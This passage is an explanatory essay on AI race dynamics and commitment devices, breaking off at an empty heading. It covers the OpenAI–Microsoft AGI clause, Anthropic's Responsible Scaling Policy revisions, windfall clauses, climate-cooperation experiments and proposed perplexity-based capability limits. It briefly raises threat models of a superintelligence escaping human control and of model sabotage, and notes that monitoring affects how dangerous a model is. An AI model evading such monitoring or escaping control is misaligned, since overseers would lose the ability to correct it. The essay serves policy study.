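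Now suppose the analyst looks for signs that the government has put the country's best chips under central control. If such signs would appear 60% of the time in a race and only 5% of the time otherwise, finding them should raise the estimated probability of a race from 30% to 84%. Finding none should lower it to 15%. This example uses invented numbers, but it illustrates why actions deserve more attention than speeches.

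Transformer reports no concerted move to centralise computing power in China. Other signs of a government race to AGI would be leading researchers suddenly ceasing to publish, an end to the release of open models, a rush to import chips even if that hurt Chinese chipmakers, and large budgets with no commercial purpose. On the evidence up to late 2026, China's government is probably not racing to AGI, though some Chinese companies are trying hard to build it.

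Secrecy makes all of this harder, but it can also reveal that a project exists. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He guessed correctly that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme. The same silence would be harder to interpret today, because a company may also stop publishing to protect its profits, as several American AI companies have done.

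Progress in AI is also much harder to check than missile numbers. Satellite photographs can show a data centre, but not whether its computers are training a superintelligence or recommending videos. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that a country could fairly easily fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that doesn't exist. Khrushchev misled other countries in this way about Soviet missiles.

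Chinese analysts can apply the same tests to the United States. They would see the world's largest clusters of AI chips, leading models that outsiders cannot download and a government plan that describes a race for dominance. Much of this comes from companies competing for customers, but it could easily look to them like the start of a national sprint.

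## Commitments that take effect when AGI arrives

A company that worries about a race to AGI can promise how it will behave when AGI is close. It might promise to add safeguards, help a rival or share its profits, but only if a specified trigger occurs. OpenAI and Anthropic both made such promises years before they expected to have to keep them. In early 2026 both companies rewrote or removed some of the most important ones.

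### Why people promise early

Suppose two companies are equally likely to build AGI first, and being first is worth 100. They could agree that the winner will give the loser 20. Each expects to pay 10 and receive 10, so the deal costs neither of them anything on average and makes losing less painful. Cautious managers would sign it. If they wait until one company has a 90% chance of winning, that company will expect to pay 18 and receive 2, and it will probably refuse.

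Disagreement about when AGI will arrive can also make a deal easier. Suppose a developer wants an investor to give up rights worth 100 if AGI arrives within ten years. The developer puts the chance of that at 50% and the investor puts it at 10%, so the developer expects to gain 50 and the investor expects to lose 10. If the developer offers something worth 30 in return, each expects to come out 20 ahead, and they can sign without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

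The difficulty is keeping these commitments once AGI arrives. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when people make it but no longer best when they have to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that wants to keep houses off a flood plain. The government can announce that it will never build flood defences there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better choice, and people who foresee this build anyway.

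A promise to pause AI development has the same weakness. Suppose the promise brings a company goodwill and recruits worth 10, and there is a 20% chance that the company will have to pause and lose 40. The expected loss is 8, so the promise is worth making. But if the trigger occurs, the company already has the goodwill and still faces the full loss of 40. If breaking the promise would damage its reputation by only 15, the company will be tempted to break it, and outsiders who foresee this will not offer the goodwill in the first place. To convince them, the company has to raise the loss from breaking the promise above 40, perhaps through a contract or a law, or hand the decision to somebody else. Promises to anyone who cannot sue, including AI systems, are especially weak.

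A company can also have a good reason to drop a promise, such as learning that a pause would not make anyone safer. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company dropped a promise for a reason like this or because keeping it was too expensive, since companies usually give the first explanation even when the second is true.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the best-known commitment triggered by AGI through OpenAI's announcements. In July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which was investing in the company. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI, but a court would have struggled to determine when a system met the definition.

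Both companies probably gained from leaving AGI vaguely defined. OpenAI could take Microsoft's money and still say that AGI would not belong to an investor. Microsoft could use everything OpenAI built before AGI, and it was giving up little if it thought AGI was far away. Both also avoided an argument over how to define a machine that neither could describe.

OpenAI's 2023 agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as a system able to earn $100 billion in profits, according to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024. That sum was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive in profits. The figure makes more sense as protection for an investor than as a description of intelligence, because Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI had the means to pay it in full. The test was still open to dispute, since a system might be able to earn $100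 billion years before it did.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). This protected Microsoft against a premature declaration, which would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. OpenAI still had to make the declaration first, and the announcement did not identify the experts or the test they would apply. The companies also made less depend on the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even for models built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

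On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Two months later they announced terms that no longer depended on AGI. The table compares the terms of October 2025 with those that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, and exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, but not exclusive |
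| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 regardless of progress in technology, up to a total cap |
| Sale of OpenAI's products through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed |

Microsoft gained payments that a declaration of AGI could not end early, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI gained a cap on what it would owe and the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors. Both avoided a possible lawsuit over the meaning of AGI. Such a lawsuit was a remote worry when AGI seemed ten years away, but by 2026 the next model could have triggered one. That risk makes it harder to plan data centres, because a company needs to know how much of its revenue it will keep.

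In September, after the new contract had replaced the October 2025 terms, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, compared the new model with the charter's definition of AGI. Under the old terms, lawyers would have asked whether Brockman had just declared AGI, and a panel might have had to examine the claim. Siegler observes that by September OpenAI had nothing to lose by using the term in its marketing. The new contract made business easier for both companies, but it also removed a procedure for testing such claims.

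### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a rival project and assist it, but only if the project is value-aligned, safety-conscious, close to building AGI and ahead of OpenAI. The charter names nobody to judge whether a project meets these conditions. It says a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but leaves the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI is therefore not bound by the two-year test, and its actual duties would depend on a later agreement with the competitor.

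Even if OpenAI had adopted the test, nobody could observe the probability. Suppose three respected forecasters put a rival's chance of building AGI within two years at 35%, 48% and 70%. Their average of 51% would trigger the duty, but their median of 48% would not. Waiting to see whether the rival succeeded would not show what the probability had been, because a project with a 60% chance of success still fails four times in ten. To forecast well, the forecasters would also need to see the rival's unreleased models, and the rival might hide its progress from OpenAI or exaggerate it to investors.

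Anthropic would be an obvious candidate for the help OpenAI promised, since it presents itself as a company devoted to safety. But in November 2026 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). And if Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, no rival can get there first, so the promise has expired without taking effect. Showing that a rival had good models and did serious safety work would not be enough to prove that OpenAI had to step aside.

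OpenAI's promise to stop competing has also become far more expensive to keep. In 2018 OpenAI was a small research organisation. By October 2025 Microsoft's stake in it was worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If OpenAI stopped competing, it would still owe that money but have much less revenue to pay it with.

index.vn's *openai updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* points out that OpenAI's new principles of April 2026, the month in which the AGI clause disappeared, do not mention stepping aside for another project. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* notes how strongly they stress the economic benefits of AI. OpenAI did not announce that it had withdrawn the old promise, and the charter was still on its website in June. Employees can therefore still quote it in an argument with their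 managers, which may be the most use anyone will get from it.

### If-then commitments

A commitment can take effect when a model gains a single dangerous capability, which might happen well before AGI. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, a developer or regulator decides that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and that development or release will wait until it is.

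Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon, as an expert adviser might. The developer of such a model would have to ensure that even determined users could not get this advice from it. It would also have to store the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them, because anyone with the weights could undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that could not do both would have to avoid releasing or even keeping the model, and in practice would have to pause development as its models approached this capability.

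People who disagree about whether or when the ability will appear can still accept this commitment. Someone who expects the ability next year also expects the safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never appear expects the company to pay only for some tests. The commitment also gives engineers a deadline, since a company that expects the ability in two years must have its defences ready by then.

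It is hard to test whether a model has reached the trigger. The ideal experiment would ask novices with a laboratory and the model to make and release a weapon, and compare them with novices who had no model, but nobody can run that. Researchers could have people practise the hardest steps with harmless substitutes, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 therefore asked models much easier questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these probably can't replace an expert, but one that does well may still be unable to help anybody build a weapon.

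### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic was the first company with such a framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the American government's rules for handling dangerous germs, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic could not provide the safeguards in time, it would pause training and release. Anthropic described the early levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined, hoping to fill them in when it knew more.

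Anthropic changed several of the triggers over the next two years, according to the log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy and adapt itself would lead to further tests instead of requiring stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before building models that needed the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard, ASL-3, to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and it put the standard into force the same month. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the greater danger came from large numbers of users. That may well be right, but a company that changes a standard shortly before having to meet it will find it hard to convince doubters.

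ASL-3 is nevertheless the best evidence that such commitments can work. To meet it, Anthropic built increasingly accurate filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) credited the old version with pushing it to develop these filters. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require companies to publish such frameworks.

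The next trigger, a model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, was harder to assess. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted in its record of updates that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold and the promise to pause.

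### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

One of Anthropic's reasons was that its tests had stopped producing clear results. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the danger was low, but passing did not show that the danger was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it could not make that case well while it was unsure how dangerous its models were.

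Anthropic also concluded that it could not meet the highest standards alone. RAND had described a level of security that would stop the most capable governments from stealing a model, and considered it "currently not possible". The American government had put competitiveness ahead of safety. Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

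Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a long pause, everyone involved had a motive to conclude that it had not.

Some of this was new to Anthropic, which had not expected its tests to be so inconclusive. But it had foreseen the problem of careless rivals in 2023. The first version allowed Anthropic to relax its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. On this point, Anthropic seems to have learned mainly that a sacrifice it had once considered in the abstract was now close, as one would expect from time inconsistency.

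The exception appeared in a footnote, and many people believed that Anthropic had made a firm commitment. Williams and Freund fault the company for failing to correct them. They add that a pause would have been a credible warning because Anthropic would have given up so much by pausing. If the company reports that a risk is unacceptable but releases the model anyway, the report will not have the same effect. Other companies that copied the original policy may now weaken theirs too. If companies cannot solve the problem separately, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

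Williams and Freund still came to see the new version more favourably, because they thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. That is a good reason to admit the problem, but it does not show that Anthropic had nothing firmer to offer. They suggest a minimum budget for safety work, or a rule that the board must approve the release of models above a certain capability. Anthropic could keep either promise whatever its competitors did.

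Version 3.0 instead requires Anthropic to publish safety goals, which it can miss without breaking the policy, and to report on its models' risks every three to six months. The chief executive and one other officer decide whether the risks are acceptable. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the decision relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

### What the new policy says about competitors

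The promise to delay still applies in version 3.0, but only in certain situations involving "highly capable" models. Anthropic defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
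| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic does not promise to delay when it is in a close race with even one careless competitor. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut their precautions most in this situation. The second promise is also hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence about every competitor. If Anthropic had four competitors and a 70% chance of getting such evidence about each, independently of the others, it would have only a 24% chance of getting it about all four. A limit that several labs adopted together would not depend on such guesses.

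In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. By July it had revised the definition of a highly capable model again. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools make research much faster but progress would otherwise have slowed, so that the overall pace stays the same. This fits the threshold's purpose of detecting the start of dramatic self-improvement, but an outsider would find the underlying estimate very hard to check. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

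Then, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic chose to slow down without any trigger. Nolan reports that it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the model's release and limits on employees' use of it. Anthropic's chief executive said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

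The delay supports Anthropic's claim that it can hold back without a binding promise. But Anthropic chose the length itself, and six weeks is short compared with the open-ended pause it had once promised. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company much, though one morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence. Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is another if-then commitment, triggered by a change in the company's own beliefs.

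### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a very different trigger, based on profits. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits for the benefit of humanity if those profits ever became enormous compared with the world economy. The promise would apply whatever kind of AI produced the profits, so the company would not have to predict or define AGI.

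Suppose the company owes nothing until its annual profit exceeds 1% of world output, and then owes 20% of the excess. If world output is $120 trillion, the threshold is $1.2 trillion. A company with a profit of $2.4 trillion would owe $240 billion and keep $2.16 trillion. No company has made a profit close to this, so signing today costs a company little. It can also afford the payment when it comes due, because the amount depends on its profit.

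Under a windfall clause, the public's claim grows with the company's profit. This is an advantage over the AGI clause. Under its $100 billion definition, extreme profitability would have helped to end Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's technology, giving the two companies opposite interests in how to measure profit. A company bound by a windfall clause would still want to report less profit, perhaps by moving it to a subsidiary or spending it on computers, so the contract would have to cover these methods. The clause could also fail if several competing companies sold AGI cheaply, because customers would then receive most of the benefit and no company might reach the threshold, even as many workers lost their wages.

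A company worth trillions would also have excellent lawyers and great political influence. Its shareholders, most of whom would have invested after the promise was made, might ask why managers had signed away hundreds of billions of dollars. A contract makes breaking the promise more expensive, but only while courts can enforce judgments against the company. If the company had a superintelligence that gave it a decisive strategic advantage, it would honour the contract only if its leaders chose to.

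### What makes a good trigger

The trigger for a commitment should be something people can observe. Otherwise each side can sincerely reach its own answer about whether it has occurred, as the three forecasters do. Someone with no stake in the answer should judge, because a company that must pause if it finds danger has a reason not to find it. The parties should agree on the test in advance, before they know which definition favours them. The duty also has to remain tolerable once the trigger occurs, or at least less damaging to the party than breaking the promise.

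| Commitment | Observable | Judged by an outsider | Test agreed in advance | Affordable when met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause, October 2025 terms | Only partly, since experts would have to interpret the definition | Yes, once OpenAI declared AGI | Yes, but the companies did not publish it | Mostly, since Microsoft kept its main licence |
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | No | No | No | No |
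| Anthropic's policy before version 3.0 | Partly | No | In detail only for the early levels | Yes for ASL-3, doubtful for higher levels |
| Windfall clause | Yes, through company accounts | Yes, by auditors and courts | Yes | Yes |

The windfall clause does best, but it solves an easier problem, because accountants have long measured profit and the money can be paid after the profit is made. A safeguard against biological weapons has to be in place before anyone uses the model to make one, so its trigger must rest on a prediction. A company could choose a warning sign that is easier to check, such as the amount of computing used in training, but this would sometimes delay harmless models and miss dangerous ones that needed less computing.

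Smaller duties that start earlier would be easier to keep. ASL-3 was manageable for Anthropic, and the company met it. The open-ended pause might have lasted years, and Anthropic gave it up before it applied. In November 2026 Amodei proposed a middle course, a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Companies would know in advance how long they had to wait, and a law could bind their competitors too. Amodei also suggested that a federal centre, rather than the companies, could decide when a pause in training was warranted. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period on its own. Legislators would still have to define "significantly more powerful", and companies would answer that question more honestly before anyone knew whose model would have to wait.

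## When a shared expectation helps rivals cooperate

A company that pauses alone cannot make its rivals pause, which is one reason Anthropic gave for dropping its promise. Rivals who all expect the same future system can instead try to agree on a limit. Their shared expectation may give them an obvious place to stop, frighten all of them enough to stop, or let them settle terms before anyone knows who will win.

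### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined two people who have to meet in New York but cannot arrange a time or place. When he asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, what they would do, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The booth's only special merit was that each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling called such an option a focal point. A focal point depends on shared background, which here included the fact that trains from New Haven arrive at Grand Central.

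AI developers who want to agree on a limit have a similar problem. They could stop at many different levels of ability, and each would prefer a level slightly above its own. "No superintelligence" and "no AI that improves itself without people" stand out among these options. Schelling noticed the same thing about poison gas in the Second World War. Both sides could recognise a rule of "no gas" without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom.

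A focal point such as a clear line helps only if each side would keep to it once it expected the others to. That is true in a trust dilemma but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where knowing where the line is will not stop either side from crossing it. A focal point also fails when people interpret it differently, as two labs that promised to stop "before AGI" probably would.

### Common threats

At their 1985 summit in Geneva, Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States. Gorbachev later recalled saying that it would, and Reagan promised the same. A superintelligence that nobody controls would be a similar enemy, because it would harm rival countries whichever of them had built it. But unlike an alien attack, a superintelligence would exist only if people chose to build it, and each government may hope to control its own.

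Suppose a government values a superintelligence under its own control at 100, one that nobody controls at −100, and having none at 0. If it thinks there is a 60% chance of losing control, building one is worth −20 on average, and it would prefer that nobody build one. If it thinks the chance is 30%, building one is worth 40 on average, and it would want to go ahead. Two governments that put the chance at 60% and 95% would both prefer a ban, despite their disagreement. A ban is much harder to negotiate if one of them puts the chance at 30%. The common threat therefore stops giving rivals a shared reason to cooperate as soon as one powerful party is confident that it can control what it builds.

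### Deals made before anyone has won

In January 1967 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids countries to claim territory on the Moon. Nobody had yet walked there, and either superpower might have been first. Each gave up its own possible claims in return for protection against the other's. The two governments had other reasons to sign, but the bargain would have been harder for Washington to accept after the American landing in July 1969. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan called this ignorance of one's future position a "veil of uncertainty". People behind it have a selfish reason to choose rules they could tolerate in any position.

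Uncertainty about who will win stops helping rivals cooperate once one of them is clearly ahead, as with the companies that would share a prize at even odds but not at nine to one. Overconfidence has the same effect. Suppose the winner of a race would have to give the loser 20, and each company thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each expects to give 14 and receive 6 on average, so both refuse, although they cannot both be right about their chances.

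### Experiments with a shared danger

Rivals who fear the same thing may still each leave the work of preventing it to the others. Economists and biologists have studied this problem with games about climate change, in which members of a group lose their money unless they jointly pay enough to avert a disaster.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) ran the best-known version with 30 groups of six students. Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group had paid in €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. If not, they all risked losing it. The risk was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the rest.

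| Risk of losing everything if the group missed the target | Average amount kept by a student in a group that paid nothing | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

A student who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. At 90% risk, that was clearly better than paying nothing, yet half the groups failed, most of them narrowly. At 10% risk, the groups were right not to pay, because each student would have had to spend €20 to prevent a 10% chance of losing at most €40. This does not show that people ignore all 10% risks, and a 10% risk of human extinction would justify a much greater effort. But leaders have to believe in the risk before they will act, and a danger they consider remote is unlikely to unite them.

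The students in that game knew exactly how much they had to pay. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when people don't know this. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and every chip earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

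In some groups the students knew all this. In others the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200, or both were random. A spinning wheel set the random values after everyone had bought their chips.

| What the students did not know | Average target proposed | Average number of chips bought by a group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
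| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the damage did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold made it collapse. Of the 20 groups that did not know the threshold, 16 bought so few chips that the loss was certain. The other four reduced its probability only to between 80% and 93%, and all four suffered the loss.

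The prices of the chips explain the difference. When the threshold is 150 and nine students have bought 15 chips each, the tenth student decides the outcome. That student can prevent a loss of €15 by spending €6 on ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, which is worthwhile even if the loss might be only €10. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the risk by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also earns €0.05 from the chip, so an expensive chip costs five times what it returns to the buyer. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. Not knowing the threshold therefore turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

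Knowing the threshold also gave the students a focal point. If ten people have to buy 150 chips, the obvious share is 15 each, and 56% of the students in the version without uncertainty bought exactly that number. In the two versions with a known threshold, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, while in the two with an unknown threshold, 82% and 75% bought fewer than they had pledged. Students who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets, but they used their proposals and pledges to encourage others to buy.

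By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth buying only if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested several ranges and found that behaviour changed sharply around such a dividing line. No group avoided the loss when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, but four in ten did when it lay between 145 and 155. Learning a little more about a threshold may therefore not help until people know it almost exactly.

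Late warnings have a similar limitation. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 40 groups played a ten-round game with an average threshold of $120. Some groups knew the threshold, while others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed this range. Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90% paid at least $120, compared with 30% of those that neither knew it nor received a warning. The share was still only 40% when the warning narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, but it was 70% when the warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132.

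Each version had only ten groups, so the difference between 30% and 70% could be due to chance, although the groups with the precise warning did pay clearly more in the second half. But only two of those ten groups paid the $132 ($22 per player) needed to be safe.

### How far the games apply to labs and states

Governments behave much like the students who did not know the threshold. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, countries agreed that warming should stay below 2°C and then pledged cuts too small to achieve it. The leading AI companies are in a similar position to the students, since there are only a handful of them and they can talk to each other but cannot force each other to act.

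The students had equal amounts of money, though, whereas some labs and countries are well ahead of others. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which software made half of each group pay the maximum for three rounds while the other half paid nothing. The players who had kept their money went on contributing much less when they were free to choose. Groups did far better if the players could announce pledges, because the richer ones could then offer to make up the difference. By analogy, an AI agreement may need the leader to show that it will give up more than the others.

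*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication helped even in culturally mixed groups but had no effect on committed free riders. In the climate games, a few selfish players were harmless if the others paid more. The limitation is more serious for AI, because one free rider with enough computers could cause the disaster alone.

The temptation to cheat is also greater in AI. A student who bought no chips saved a few euros, but a country that secretly builds a superintelligence may hope to dominate everyone else. But states can inspect each other and punish cheating, which the students could not do. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often governments would cooperate. The reasoning about prices transfers better, because it applies to anyone who asks what their own restraint would achieve. If a lab's next training run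 would certainly cross the line, the lab itself benefits greatly from stopping it. If the run would add one percentage point to the risk, the lab bears the whole loss from stopping and gets only part of the benefit.

### Why nobody knows where AI becomes dangerous

In the climate games, the students at least knew the range in which the threshold lay. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous AI. Better algorithms and data also let developers train a more capable model with the same amount of computing, so a threshold defined by computing goes out of date. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations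 to train, and many took far less. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ operations would have missed these models, including some that had advanced the frontier.

Measuring the model itself avoids that problem, but the uncertainty remains. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly they predict text. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A lab that had set a limit 0.1 below its best model's log-perplexity would have had four and a half years to prepare at the old rate, but less than eight months at the new one.

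The danger also depends on the company running the model. A company that can monitor its models well may safely run one that would be dangerous elsewhere, so better safeguards move the threshold at which a model becomes dangerous. There may also be no single threshold. If the danger from AI rises gradually, each step adds a little risk and no step is obviously the one to refuse. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) showed that the shape of the risk curve strongly affects whether a group can sustain cooperation.

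Rivals could choose a line that is safely below the possible danger. For the students, that meant aiming for 200 chips. About a third of those who did not know the threshold proposed this target, but none of their groups bought more than 120. Choosing a safe line does not make people keep to it, because crossing it slightly probably does no harm. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend treaties that give countries some other reason to comply. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined. If enough countries join, the others lose more by staying out than they would save by ignoring the rules. Countries that control the supply of advanced computer chips could similarly restrict access for countries that stay outside an AI treaty.

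### OpenAI's proposed limits and Anthropic's reply

In September 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) described the two companies' agreement on slowing down as a rare moment. Later proposals were attempts to turn that agreement into a rule. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

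Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. They want shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind. In terms of the chip game, they asked the group to agree on a target without proposing a number. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

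They did suggest measuring it by perplexity, which Pachocki (2026) had proposed a week earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, as a way for labs to compare their models. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. A model that always gave the correct piece a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower score. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from learning to predict text. Labs could promise not to go below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

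Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought that perplexity had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Labs measure perplexity after the first stage of training, before models learn to write code and solve scientific problems through reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would miss the gains from this second stage and encourage labs to put more effort into it.

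Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. A lab approaching a limit would want a worse score, and it might get one by leaving out training material that resembled the test. The model would then predict the test badly but be just as capable at everything else. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that each company used its own text and units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. A common limit would require both companies to use the same test, probably one that neither could see in advance.

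In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, which seems right. Perplexity tracks efficiency improvements that a limit on computing would miss. Using it together with tests of the finished model would make evasion harder than using either alone.

Under OpenAI's proposal, labs would have to agree on a measure, a first limit and what counts as good monitoring. As with if-then commitments, they would not have to agree on when superintelligence will arrive or how likely it is to escape control. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that 16 AI companies signed if-then safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

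Enforcing any limit requires labs to reveal their progress so that others can check it, which also informs their rivals. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures show competitors more clearly where it stands. Anthropic's figures include three unreleased models, and 机器之心 reports that the one from November is considerably more capable than the company's best public model. A deal that depends on nobody knowing who will win becomes harder to make as rivals learn more about each other, so they would do well to settle the terms before they share all their measurements.

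### The Manchester Compact and the American bill

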